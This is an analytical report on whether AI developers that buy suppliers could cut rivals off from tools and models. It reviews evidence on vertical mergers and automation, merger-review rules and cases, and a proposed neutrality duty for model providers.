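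The evidence that vertical mergers bring benefits is thinner than the older surveys suggested. Crawford and colleagues note that few studies have documented the removal of double markups, although lawyers and economists often treat it as nearly certain. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce found that markups at American factories rose after a merger or acquisition, but productivity did not. But their data include mergers between competitors, so the higher markups may have little to do with owning a supplier.

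Lafontaine and Slade have since become more cautious. In *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers* (2021), they concluded that the evidence gives too little guidance for a general presumption about purely vertical mergers. Crawford and colleagues had reached much the same view two years earlier, writing that the "jury is still out". Economists can still reach a favourable verdict on these mergers by keeping only the studies that best separate cause from coincidence, but this leaves fewer studies in a literature that already covers few industries. The consultancy Cornerstone Research, in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis* (2025), still describes a wide range of outcomes. It recommends that investigators start from what people in the industry expect a merger to do, then look for the economic theory that fits.

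The results support that recommendation. Owners withheld sports channels, which rivals could not replace, and Boehm and Sonntag found that supply relationships broke most often where suppliers had few competitors. In cement, there was little evidence of foreclosure. An average over all vertical mergers is therefore a poor guide to a merger whose supplier has no close substitute.

### Applying the results to AI

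AI models can be out of date within a year, whereas cement changes little over decades. Of the studies above, Boehm and Sonntag's comes closest to AI, because more of its broken relationships were in computer and electronics manufacturing than in most other sectors. But they counted a relationship as active in a given year if it existed on any day of that year, so their data would show no break if a supplier cut off a customer in March and resumed in June. In AI, losing an important tool for three months could matter.

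The larger gap concerns innovation. Most of the industry studies measure prices, sales or which products a distributor carries, and none of these measures whether a cutoff slows a rival's research. Slowing research is how a cutoff would do the most harm in AI, because developers compete largely on what their models can do. A laboratory experiment by Allain and colleagues comes closer, because it studies investment.

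Some of these patterns probably carry over to AI. A developer with several comparable tools should lose less from being cut off than one that depends on a single tool, as firms with alternative suppliers did in Boehm and Sonntag's data. Their measure of alternatives counts any supplier in the same broad industry, including some that could not have made the missing part, so it may understate how much a true substitute helps.

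The sports channel result also suggests which developers would gain from withholding. A cutoff was profitable only if the cable company could serve nearly everyone in the region. The 85 percent threshold doesn't carry over to AI, since a developer can sell to customers almost anywhere. But closing a popular tool to rivals would still be profitable only if enough of the customers they lost switched to the tool's owner, which favours a developer that already leads the market. A small developer that withheld a tool would mostly help its larger competitors, so it would have little reason to do it unless it wanted the tool's engineers or expected that delaying rivals would let it reach some breakthrough first.

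Researchers will not soon have enough AI takeovers to study them separately. Across every industry and 14 years, Boehm and Sonntag found only 199 relationships in which the supplier had merged with the customer's competitor. For an AI input without a substitute, the best available guess from their work is the 13 percent fall in sales among firms with no alternative. The average fall for all affected firms was about 4 percent and could have been zero. The guess covers only the customer's immediate loss of sales, since they followed sales for two years after each merger, which is too short to show whether a temporary setback made a firm lose its place in the next generation of products.

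## How unequal access to automation shifts market share

Losing access to a technology hurts a firm only as much as the technology was worth to it. Economists have estimated what automation is worth by comparing factories that installed robots with factories that did not, and more recently by studying firms that use AI. In nearly all of this research, the technology was for sale to any firm, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a case where a supplier cuts off rivals.

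### Robots in Spanish and French factories

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016, which asked every four years whether a firm used robots. Firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 employed over 50 percent more people in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never adopted them employed over 20 percent fewer. Robots cannot explain the whole difference, because adopters were already larger and more productive before they bought any.

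To isolate the effect of the robots, the researchers compared each firm with its own past and gave extra weight to non-adopters that had looked likely to adopt. They estimated that robots raised a firm's output by almost 25 percent within four years and its employment by about 10 percent. Some doubt remains about cause and effect because, in the weighted comparison, firms that would have robots four years later already seemed to be producing 7 or 8 percent more than expected, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

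When robot users went from none of an industry's sales to half of them, firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs and 11 to 13 percent of their output. But robot users' share of sales also rises automatically if non-adopters shrink for some unrelated reason, which would produce the same pattern. Koch and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring the number of robots installed in each industry. Robot users still pulled ahead of non-adopters as robots spread, but the loss to non-adopters was too small to distinguish from zero.

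Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. The 598 that bought robots accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew about 20 percent more than that of similar firms, or 9 percent more when larger firms are given more weight. The researchers warn that firms with better growth prospects may be more likely to buy robots.

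They also measured how much each firm competed with robot buyers. For example, two otherwise similar metalworking firms might have different sidelines, one selling car parts against highly automated competitors and the other selling furniture fittings against firms with few robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in competitors' robot adoption was associated with 2.5 percent lower employment and 2.1 percent lower value added, though the effect on value added is uncertain and could be zero. When every firm counts equally, the loss is about 1 percent on both measures. If losses grow in proportion, a firm would lose roughly 5 to 10 percent of its value added when competitors with half the market adopted robots, somewhat less than in Spain.

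Among exporters, for which the researchers had price data, robot buyers cut their prices. This supports the explanation that competitors shrink because they face cheaper products. Cutting rivals off from a supplier would hurt them in the same way.

### Whether the largest firms gain most

A cutoff could concentrate a market only if the gains went to one firm or a few. In *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020) examined how the gains from robots were distributed among firms in six European countries from 2004 to 2013. They knew how many robots each industry had but not which firms owned them, so they compared how firms of different sizes fared as their industry automated. The table shows the change in sales over five years when an industry's stock of robots doubles, calculated from their estimates.

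| Firms, by initial sales | Change in sales | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | −2.7% | Yes |
| Second fifth | +0.5% | No |
| Middle fifth | +1.7% | No |
| Fourth fifth | +3.1% | Yes |
| Largest fifth | +3.2% | Only weakly |

The second-largest fifth of firms gained as much as the largest fifth, and the gain for the top tenth alone could be zero. Robots helped larger firms pull away from small ones, but these sales figures show no sign that the leader pulled away from its nearest competitors.

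Gains in productivity and pricing power were more concentrated at the top. Productivity rose only among the firms that were already the most productive, and markups rose only among the 10% of firms that already had the highest. To remove the influence of local causes, the researchers also predicted each industry's robot use from installations in other countries. The estimates for the top firms were still positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

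Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found a stronger link among listed companies in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. Where robots per worker were one standard deviation higher, the largest 1 percent of firms had a share of industry sales about 10 percentage points higher, and their average share was 30 percent. But one standard deviation is roughly a tenfold difference in robots per worker, because industries differ so much. The largest firms' share of employment hardly changed, as one would expect if they grew by adding robots instead of people.

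Their explanation is that automating carries a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales. When robots become cheaper, large firms that already use them expand, which raises concentration, and medium-sized firms start buying them, which lowers it. In their model, the fall in robot prices over two decades explains about half of the rise in sales concentration in American manufacturing, but if robots became cheap enough, further price cuts would reduce concentration.

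A cutoff would interfere with the second effect. The owner would keep expanding, while the medium-sized firms that would have caught up could not buy the robots. The model does not cover this case, because every firm in it can buy robots on the same terms.

Evidence on computer systems also suggests that exclusivity matters. Südekum and colleagues found that ordinary software, databases and computing equipment gave top firms no special advantage, perhaps because nearly everyone already had them. They also cite the economist James Bessen, who found that industries became more concentrated where firms used proprietary information systems, and that the top four firms in those industries had relatively higher productivity. A system built for one firm's own use resembles a withheld input more than a robot that anyone can order does. However, large firms are also the ones that can afford to build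 such systems.

### AI users and AI developers

*Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026), a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates firms that use AI from those that develop it. It found that firms that adopted non-generative AI, such as systems that forecast demand or detect fraud, did not gain significantly more market power. Among developers, sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. Firms that patented AI also raised their markups faster, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is part of what they sell.

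The contrast fits the evidence on proprietary systems. A firm's competitors can also buy any widely sold AI product it uses, whereas a developer decides who gets its technology. But the paper's link between innovation and sales is a correlation, and causation could run the other way if firms that already dominate their markets can afford more AI research.

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) found that the link between AI use and concentration has faded in the United States. They measured AI use by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared changes across nearly 90 industries. From 2010 to 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with a rise of 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of industry sales. From 2019 to 2025, the rise was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.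 Markups still rose faster where AI hiring grew, by about 5 percent in the earlier period and 4 percent in the later one.

They explain the change with a model like the one for robots. Concentration rises while only large firms use AI, peaks when about 15 percent of firms have adopted it, and then falls as smaller firms catch up. About 18 percent of American businesses used AI around the end of 2025, which would put the country just past the peak. Other surveys give much higher figures. In a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives conducted at about the same time, 69 percent of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

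The link may seem to fade partly because the researchers measured AI use through job advertisements. A small firm can subscribe to a chatbot without advertising for anyone with AI skills, so this measure may miss much of the adoption since 2022. The model assumes that any firm willing to pay the fixed cost can buy AI at the going price, so its prediction that concentration will fall depends on suppliers continuing to serve all of these firms.

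Whether AI favours large or small firms may depend on which input becomes cheaper. Firooz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roxana Mihet and two co-authors, who found that cheaper computing, such as that from Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms with a lot of data. They also found that better language models helped smaller firms that had made less use of AI, and that concentration fell. If they are right, withholding a capable model would deprive smaller firms of a tool that helps them catch up.

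Studies of generative AI mostly measure individual tasks, so they are weaker evidence about market share. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reviews experiments in fields such as software development, customer support and law, in which AI cut task times by between 15 percent and more than half. Less experienced workers gained most. A firm with less experienced staff might therefore lose more from a cutoff than one with experts, but its customers would notice only if the saved time had led to lower prices or better products.

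There is even less evidence about agents, which can take over whole sequences of tasks. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, a 2025 paper on generative and agentic AI, argues that these systems could help small firms enter a market by doing work that once required more employees. It also lists restrictive models and limited access to data among the risks, and concludes that the effect varies with a firm's size, abilities and access to the necessary inputs.

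### Firms that chose not to adopt and firms that were refused

The Spanish and French firms without robots could have bought them, but a firm whose competitor has just bought its supplier wanted the technology and often already relied on it. These differences bias the estimates in both directions.

Adoption studies probably overstate what the owner gains, because stronger firms adopt automation, including AI, first and would have grown faster anyway. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found across 15 OECD countries that larger firms used advanced digital technologies more, even after adjusting for sector, and that firms with better skills and more digital equipment were more likely to adopt them. Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure, so some of this bias may remain.

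The same studies probably understate what a competitor loses when it is refused robots. Many firms don't use robots because they would gain little from them. Koch and colleagues found that among firms of similar size, those with more skilled workers were less likely to adopt, which fits their theory that complex work is harder to automate. A maker of custom machinery may lose almost nothing without robots, while a warehouse company that has organised its building around them loses a great deal. The gains of firms that did adopt, 20 to 25 percent in the main Spanish and French estimates, are a better guide to what a refused firm loses, although they may include some growth that these firms would have had without robots.

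Adopters in these studies competed with other adopters, and some of the benefit went to customers through lower prices. A firm with sole use of a technology would face less pressure to pass the benefit on. But the studies compare having robots with having none, while a firm refused a product can often buy something similar, in which case it loses only the advantage of the best product over the next best.

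The direction of the overall bias therefore depends largely on whether refused firms can buy a close substitute. The adoption studies overstate the effect of a cutoff when they can, and are more likely to understate the damage to competitors when they can't, as was the case with Kiva's robots for about four years.

Even a large advantage takes time to concentrate a market. Suppose five firms each have 20 percent of a market whose total size is fixed, and one of them gains sole use of a technology that raises its output by 25 percent, the Spanish figure. Its share rises to 25 percent. Reaching 49 percent would take four such gains in total, or 16 years at four years each, and its competitors would have to fail to match any of them. AI developers might go through four rounds much faster, since a model can be out of date within a year, but the leader would still have to keep each new advantage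 to itself.

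## What competition authorities have found and what they can stop

Most firms in the automation studies could buy robots or software from any supplier, so those studies are little help in predicting whether a particular owner will withhold a particular supplier's product. Competition authorities must judge this one deal at a time, usually before the purchase closes, and they can demand emails, contracts and profit figures that researchers rarely see. They have stopped several large takeovers of suppliers. They have had much less success with purchases the size of Kiva or Grohmann, and they are unlikely to stop a firm from withholding technology it already owns.

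### Ability, incentive and effect

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers. The FTC withdrew its support for the two agencies' 2020 guidelines on vertical mergers, saying they relied on unsound economic theories. In 2023 the agencies issued new guidelines covering all mergers. In February 2025, after the change of government, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the 2023 guidelines in force, partly because rewriting guidelines takes so much time and money.

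The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 5* sets out the test for vertical mergers. An investigator asks whether the merged firm could limit its rivals' access to something they use to compete, and whether it would gain by doing so. Its ability to limit access depends on how badly the rivals need the product and whether they have good substitutes, while its incentive depends mainly on how closely it competes with them. The investigator also considers how much those rivals matter to competition, since weakening a marginal firm changes little for customers.

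If the supplier has more than half of its market, the agencies generally infer that it has monopoly power or is close to it. Kiva had no comparable competitor in the United States, so it would have passed that mark. The agencies treat company documents that discuss cutting off rivals as strong evidence, but they are not much reassured when there are none. They also count earlier cutoffs against a buyer, so Amazon's record with Kiva would matter if Amazon bought another supplier that its competitors used. They give little weight to a promise to keep supplying rivals if keeping that promise would be against the owner's interest.

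The agencies also worry about what an owner learns by continuing to supply its rivals. Orders reveal how much a customer expects to sell, and technical questions reveal what it is building. Some customers may switch to a worse supplier to protect their plans, which may have happened when Western Digital bought the disk maker Komag.

The European Commission's new merger guidelines take effect in January 2027, and until then the Commission applies its 2004 and 2008 guidelines. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the new guidelines refine its approach to foreclosure and give more attention to innovation and investment. The April draft kept the established order of questions: whether the merged firm could foreclose its rivals, whether it would want to, and whether competition would suffer.

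To judge whether a merged firm would have an incentive to withhold a product, Commission staff proposed estimating what share of customers would leave the rivals (L in the vertical arithmetic described earlier) and what share of those would move to the merged firm (D). The staff did not want this result to be decisive, and would also count later gains, for instance if a cutoff deprived rivals of the scale or data they needed to improve. This could allow the Commission to object to an AI deal even if withholding the product would lose money at first. It would also make mistakes more likely, because future gains are harder to measure than present margins.

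ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, argued that the Commission should have to show dominance, a stricter test than a significant degree of market power, because vertical mergers are usually less harmful and more clearly save costs. It also disputed the staff's view that supply contracts are temporary and easy to renegotiate. The statistical studies only partly support ERT's first point, since harm seems to depend heavily on whether rivals have substitutes. American judges have been closer to ERT's view of contracts than to the Commission's.

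The EU can also object to a merger without evidence that the buyer is likely to cut off rivals. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* describes entrenchment of a dominant position as a separate ground for objection, which the Commission drew largely from its decision to block the travel site Booking from buying the flight seller Etraveli. Booking's appeal is still pending. Because this ground covers only dominant firms, it fits a purchase by Nvidia better than one by an AI developer with several close competitors.

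### The evidence that decided four cases

The table lists four deals in which American authorities feared that the merged firm would use a supplier against its rivals. Prices are approximate and exclude debt.

| Deal | Price | What rivals needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research and KLA-Tencor | $10.6 billion | Machines that inspect and measure chips during production | Abandoned in October 2016 |
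| AT&T and Time Warner | $85 billion | Television channels such as CNN and TNT | Completed in June 2018 after the government lost in court |
| Nvidia and Arm | $40 billion | Designs for processors | Abandoned in February 2022 |
| Illumina and Grail | $8 billion | Machines that read DNA | Completed in August 2021, reversed in June 2024 |

Lam sold chip factories machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and KLA sold them machines that check the results. Lam's competitors used KLA's machines to develop their own, and they needed each new model early enough to design equipment for the next generation of chips. The Justice Department concluded that a merged firm could delay that access. The companies had been negotiating binding promises with the department, and dropped the merger when it ended those talks. No court heard the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it was. The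 theory is still useful for AI because a rival that receives every machine it orders can fall behind if each one arrives six months late.

The FTC made a similar argument in December 2021, when it sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. Constantine Cannon's *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the Switzerland*, a law firm's summary, reports that Arm had more than a thousand licensees and that the industry called it "Switzerland" because it licensed to everyone. The FTC identified three markets where Nvidia would have reason to end this neutrality: networking chips for data centres, chips for driver-assistance systems, and Arm-based processors for cloud companies. Skadden's *FTC Sues to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) describes the FTC's allegation that Nvidia could withhold, delay or degrade access to Arm's technology.

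Arm's licensees also gave it confidential information about their products so that its engineers could help with design and testing. They could do this safely because Arm did not compete with them. The FTC argued that licensees would stop trusting Arm once Nvidia, a rival, owned it, and that Arm would drop useful features that threatened Nvidia's sales. Both harms could occur even if Nvidia never refused anyone a licence.

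Fortune (2021) reported that Nvidia promised to keep Arm's licensing open and spend more on Arm's research. In its formal reply to the FTC, *Answer and Defenses of Respondents*, Nvidia argued that more and better Arm processors would increase demand for its graphics chips, so it would gain from licensing to everyone. The argument is plausible for processors that work alongside Nvidia's graphics chips, but weaker for networking and car chips, where a licensee's sale could directly replace one of Nvidia's. Arm also earned only a small royalty on each chip, while Nvidia would have earned the whole margin on any sale it won from a licensee.

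Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm about two months after the FTC's complaint, so no court ruled on the case. The FTC's case rested on Arm's position in the industry and on its licensees' fears. The FTC called it the first abandonment of a litigated vertical merger in many years and thanked the authorities in the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea for their cooperation. Nvidia would have had to satisfy several of these authorities, and any one of them could have made the deal unworkable.

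Illumina's purchase of Grail is better documented. Grail had developed a blood test that looks for many kinds of cancer at once, and several companies were working on competing tests. All of them relied on Illumina's DNA-sequencing machines. Illumina had founded Grail and later sold most of its stake, and in 2020 it agreed to buy the company back. The FTC sued in 2021, but Illumina completed the purchase that August while the case and a separate European review were still going on.

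In December 2023 a federal appeals court found enough evidence to support the FTC's main conclusions, that rivals had no adequate substitute for Illumina's machines and that Illumina would earn far more from selling a Grail test than from supplying the developer of a competing one. Illumina could also hurt a rival in small ways that a contract might miss, "such as by making late deliveries or subtly reducing the level of support services", in the court's words.

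Illumina had offered every American customer a 12-year contract that guaranteed access and prices. The FTC had given the offer almost no weight because it would not fully restore the competition that existed before the merger. The court ruled that this standard was too strict, and that Illumina only had to show that the merger was no longer likely to reduce competition substantially with the offer in place. The judges sent the case back to the FTC, but Illumina announced within days that it would give up Grail. By then the European Commission had also ordered it to sell.

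AT&T also made an offer to its competitors, which helped it win the case. AT&T owned the satellite service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned channels that DirecTV's competitors carried. The Justice Department's expert, Carl Shapiro, argued that AT&T would demand higher fees for the channels because some viewers would switch to DirecTV if talks with another distributor failed. He estimated that the average household's television bill would rise by less than 50 cents a month. The department didn't argue that AT&T would remove the channels for good, which would have cost too much in lost fees.

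Judge Richard Leon found the estimate unreliable in 2018, mainly because its figures for how many viewers would switch came from weak sources. He gave more weight to the study by AT&T's expert, Dennis Carlton, described earlier. After the government sued, Time Warner had offered to arbitrate disputes with distributors for seven years and to let them keep its channels during each dispute. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019, partly because Shapiro's model did not account for this offer.

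Events after the merger gave the government's case some support. HBO, which Time Warner also owned, was unavailable on the satellite service Dish from November 2018 until 2021 because of a dispute over terms. It was HBO's first blackout on any distributor. But a single blackout cannot show that the merger was the cause, since distributors also have fee disputes with unaffiliated channels.

Judges often accept supply promises, even if the agencies distrust them. A federal judge did so again in 2023, after Microsoft, which was buying the game publisher Activision, offered competitors ten-year contracts for Call of Duty. An AI developer that wanted to buy a popular tool could therefore improve its chances in court by signing such contracts before the trial. Promises to supply a model through an interface would be easier to check than promises of engineering support, because customers can measure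 the model's speed and error rates. They would be much harder to check if the developer gave its own products each new version first.

### Why authorities seldom reach a Kiva-style cutoff

In 2012, American law required companies to report most purchases worth more than $68.2 million and wait before completing them. Amazon's $775 million purchase of Kiva was above that threshold, and it closed about two months after the announcement without a challenge. At the time, the guidelines on vertical mergers dated from 1984, and Kiva had just told its customers that it would keep selling to them.

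Even under today's test, the hard part would be showing an effect on competition. Amazon's worldwide sales in 2012 were $61 billion, less than 2 percent of total American retail sales. If an authority treated all of retail as one market, the loss of Kiva's robots would barely affect competition. The authority's case would have been stronger in a narrower market, such as storing and shipping goods for online merchants, but Amazon was only beginning to build that business, so the authority would have had to predict how much it would grow.

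Many tool suppliers are smaller than Kiva. The American reporting threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, which is more than Tesla's initial payment for Grohmann. The agencies may challenge smaller purchases, but they first have to learn of them. In 2025 they introduced a longer reporting form that asked merging companies to describe their supply relationships with each other and with competitors. A Texas judge struck it down on 12 February 2026. According to Crowell's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement*, the FTC could not name one past illegal merger that the new form would have caught. In March, Koenig (2026) reported in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* that the agencies had gone back to the old form while they considered another rule.

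The EU's main threshold depends on sales, whatever the purchase price. Normally at least two of the companies must each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. A young AI company can be worth billions and still fall far below that level, as Hugging Face does with about $150 million in annual revenue worldwide. Some member states let their own authorities examine smaller deals and pass them to the Commission.

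In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli firm whose software divides work among large groups of AI chips, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's sales were too low to trigger EU review, but Italy asked the Commission to take the case under a national law that lets Italy call in small deals for review. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, after finding that customers could use other software of this kind and that Run:ai did not have a significant position. Nvidia completed the purchase and is now disputing the Commission's right to review it.

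Nvidia relies on the Illumina ruling of September 2024, in which the EU's highest court held that countries could not pass a merger to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. The Commission therefore had no authority to order the sale of Grail, though by then Illumina had already spun it off. Italy did have the power to call in the Run:ai deal, but Nvidia argues that using it to pass the deal to the Commission leaves companies unable to tell in advance which purchases need approval. The EU's General Court will rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will lose its most practical way to examine small AI suppliers unless governments change the thresholds. Even if the Commission wins, it will still depend on a national authority to notice the deal and act in time.

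The Commission's new guidelines also make some small purchases easier through an "innovation shield" for deals that involve start-ups and research projects. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, the draft would have led the Commission to clear such deals, including on foreclosure, if they met certain conditions. The shield helps founders who want to sell their company, but start-ups also make many of the tools that AI developers depend on. How much it weakens the EU's control over these purchases will depend on how strictly the Commission applies the conditions.

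Companies can obtain a supplier's people and technology without buying the supplier. Google paid $2.4 billion in 2025 to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire its chief executive and other senior staff. Authorities can treat such an arrangement as a merger. In 2024 the British authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff was a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but closed the matter when the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling. The authorities could still investigate a hiring deal that removed an important supplier, but they might learn of it only after the engineers had moved, and ordering people back to their old employer is not a realistic remedy.

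Once a company owns a technology, it has wide freedom under American law to refuse customers. The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the town's four mountains and had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, Aspen Highlands. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up a profitable arrangement and turned away paying customers without a convincing business reason.

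The US Supreme Court narrowed the Aspen exception in 2004, in a case brought by a customer of a competing telephone company who said Verizon had given that company poor access to its network. The judges held that antitrust law created no duty to help a competitor in this way, and placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. They reasoned that forced sharing would weaken the incentive to build such networks and require courts to set prices and terms, a task they are poorly suited to. The decision, known as Trinko, left the exception in place, but later courts have rarely applied it.

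Amazon's treatment of Kiva's customers resembles the Aspen case in one respect, since Amazon ended sales that Kiva had made willingly and profitably. But Amazon could have pointed to its own need for the robots, and a customer would have had to show that the refusal gave Amazon a monopoly or was likely to. Similarly, an AI developer that stops selling model access to a competitor might cite limited computing power, security or a breach of its terms. To win, the competitor would have to convince a judge that these were pretexts.

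As described earlier, European law is somewhat less forgiving towards a dominant firm that cuts off existing customers. In September 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on abuse of dominance that cover refusal to supply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach* explains that the final version relies less on presumptions of harm than the 2024 draft did. The rules still do not cover a developer with a large but contested market share.

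### Blocking a purchase, undoing it or accepting promises

Blocking a purchase keeps the supplier independent, and the authority doesn't have to supervise anyone afterwards. Arm sold shares to the public in 2023 and still licenses its designs to Nvidia's competitors. But an independent supplier isn't necessarily neutral. Arm has begun to compete with some of its licensees, and Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating whether Arm is using its designs to gain an advantage over them.

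The American agencies now seem less eager to block deals. The Global Legal Post describes their approach as pragmatic and friendly to deals. By July 2026 they had settled at least 12 merger investigations under the Trump administration, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Many of these settlements let a merger proceed if the companies sold part of the business. Such sales work well when two competitors overlap in a few products or towns, but they are of little use when the supplier has only one tool and the buyer wants it, because selling that tool would cancel the deal.

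Undoing a completed purchase is slower than blocking one. Illumina owned Grail for almost three years, but the EU had ordered it to keep the two businesses apart during the review, so Grail still had its own managers, staff and product when it became independent again. Amazon was under no such order when it bought Kiva, and by 2014 Kiva's software and staff had changed so much that an authority would have had to rebuild the company as well as separate it. Authorities may have even less time to act when the supplier makes AI tools, because a buyer can merge the code into its own product within months.

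The remaining remedy is a promise to keep supplying rivals. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that Ferguson has said the FTC disfavours remedies that regulate a company's conduct. The main objection is that an authority has to monitor the company for years, while the company knows far more about its own products and can find ways to comply only on paper.

Google largely kept the promise it made when it bought the flight-software company ITA. Travel sites such as Kayak used ITA's software to search for fares and feared that Google would withdraw it. In 2011 the Justice Department allowed the $700 million purchase on condition that Google license the software on reasonable terms for five years and continue to develop it. The sites kept their access, but Google's own flight search grew, helped by its place in Google's search results, which the conditions did not cover. After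 the five years, Google closed a version of the software that it offered to small developers, though large customers could still license it.

A promise to supply rivals worked less well in rocket motors. In 2018 the FTC allowed Northrop Grumman to buy Orbital ATK, one of only two American makers of large solid-fuel motors, on condition that it supply competing missile makers on equal terms and protect their confidential information. Northrop and Boeing were then preparing bids for a new generation of nuclear missiles, but Boeing withdrew in 2019. It complained that Northrop's control of the motors gave it an unfair advantage, and that Northrop had taken so long to agree on how to protect Boeing's data that Boeing had too little time to prepare a competitive price. Northrop, the only bidder, won the $13.3 billion contract in 2020. The FTC looked into the complaint but announced no penalty.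 Boeing may have had other reasons to withdraw, but even if its complaint was right, a later fine would not have reopened the competition.

China's experience with Nvidia shows how a promise to keep supplying customers can fail when governments interfere. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, which makes the networking equipment that connects AI chips in data centres. China's market regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying its graphics chips and Mellanox's equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms, let them buy each separately and keep both compatible with competitors' products. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions, and said it would investigate further.

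The finding is poor evidence that Nvidia chose to foreclose its Chinese rivals. Since 2022 the US government had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, so Nvidia could not keep every promise without breaking American law. The regulator announced the finding during trade talks between the two countries and published few details of the violation. Nvidia said it complied with the law. In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. We can learn more from the case about promises that depend on several governments than about a supplier's temptation to favour its own business.

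Google's promise concerned a single product that its customers already used, so a missing feature or a higher price would have been easy to see. Northrop's customer needed close cooperation on a design that did not exist yet, with a deadline it could not move. Access to an AI model falls between these cases, because a customer can quickly detect a lost connection or a slower answer but has no way to know which improvements the owner is keeping for itself.

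### A neutrality duty for model providers

Merger review covers only purchases, and refusal-to-deal law covers only a few refusals. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule that would apply at all times to any provider that sells outside companies access to its models. The provider could not discriminate unreasonably in access, speed, price or quality among customers in a similar position, and it would have to treat outsiders as it treats its own applications and those of companies in which it has a stake. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms.

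Their main example is Windsurf, which lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models at short notice in 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Anthropic said it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and one of its founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing coding product. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off for these reasons.

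Providers could still charge different prices for different levels of service, and could refuse customers involved in crime, fraud or security threats. Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to introduce the duty: a law passed by Congress, an FTC regulation, a court order in an antitrust case, or voluntary commitments by the providers. They prefer a law because an FTC regulation would face lawsuits over the agency's powers, a court order would bind only one company, and providers have little reason to enforce a rule against themselves. The fate of the federal net neutrality rules supports their choice. A US appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the communications regulator lacked the power to impose them.

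The case for the duty depends on how much power the providers have. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI's share had been half at the end of 2023. Opponents of regulation can cite these figures as proof that customers switch when a better model appears, so a provider that mistreats them will soon lose them. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can be as harmful as a long one, because in a fast-moving field a small head start compounds and can turn into lasting control of the market. The fall in OpenAI's share since 2023 is evidence against the claim that a head start compounds.

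A neutrality rule would also require someone to decide which customers are in a similar position. A start-up and a subsidiary of the provider's largest competitor might buy the same service, but the subsidiary could use the answers to train a competing model. If the provider refused to sell to the subsidiary, a regulator would have to determine whether it was protecting its research or trying to weaken a rival. OpenAI's planned cutoff of Cursor raised the same difficulty. An exception broad enough to cover every such concern would make the rule largely ineffective.

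A provider without enough computing power for all its customers has to ration it, and will usually put its own products and largest contracts first. A strict rule would make it share the shortage equally, even if customers had paid for different assurances, while a looser one would let it describe almost any favouritism as capacity planning. The regulator would need regular data on response times, limits and prices, so the proposed law includes transparency duties.

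Forced access may also weaken the incentive to build better models, the concern behind the Trinko decision. This concern is weaker here than it was for telephone networks, because the rule would let providers set their own prices and would cover only those already selling to outsiders. But a provider that found the duty too burdensome could avoid it by selling only finished applications and reserving its best model for them, which would leave independent developers with less access than they have now. The rule also would not apply to a company that bought a coding tool and stopped selling it to any outsider, as Amazon did with Kiva's robots.

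## Chips and cloud computing: deals and inquiries of 2025 and 2026

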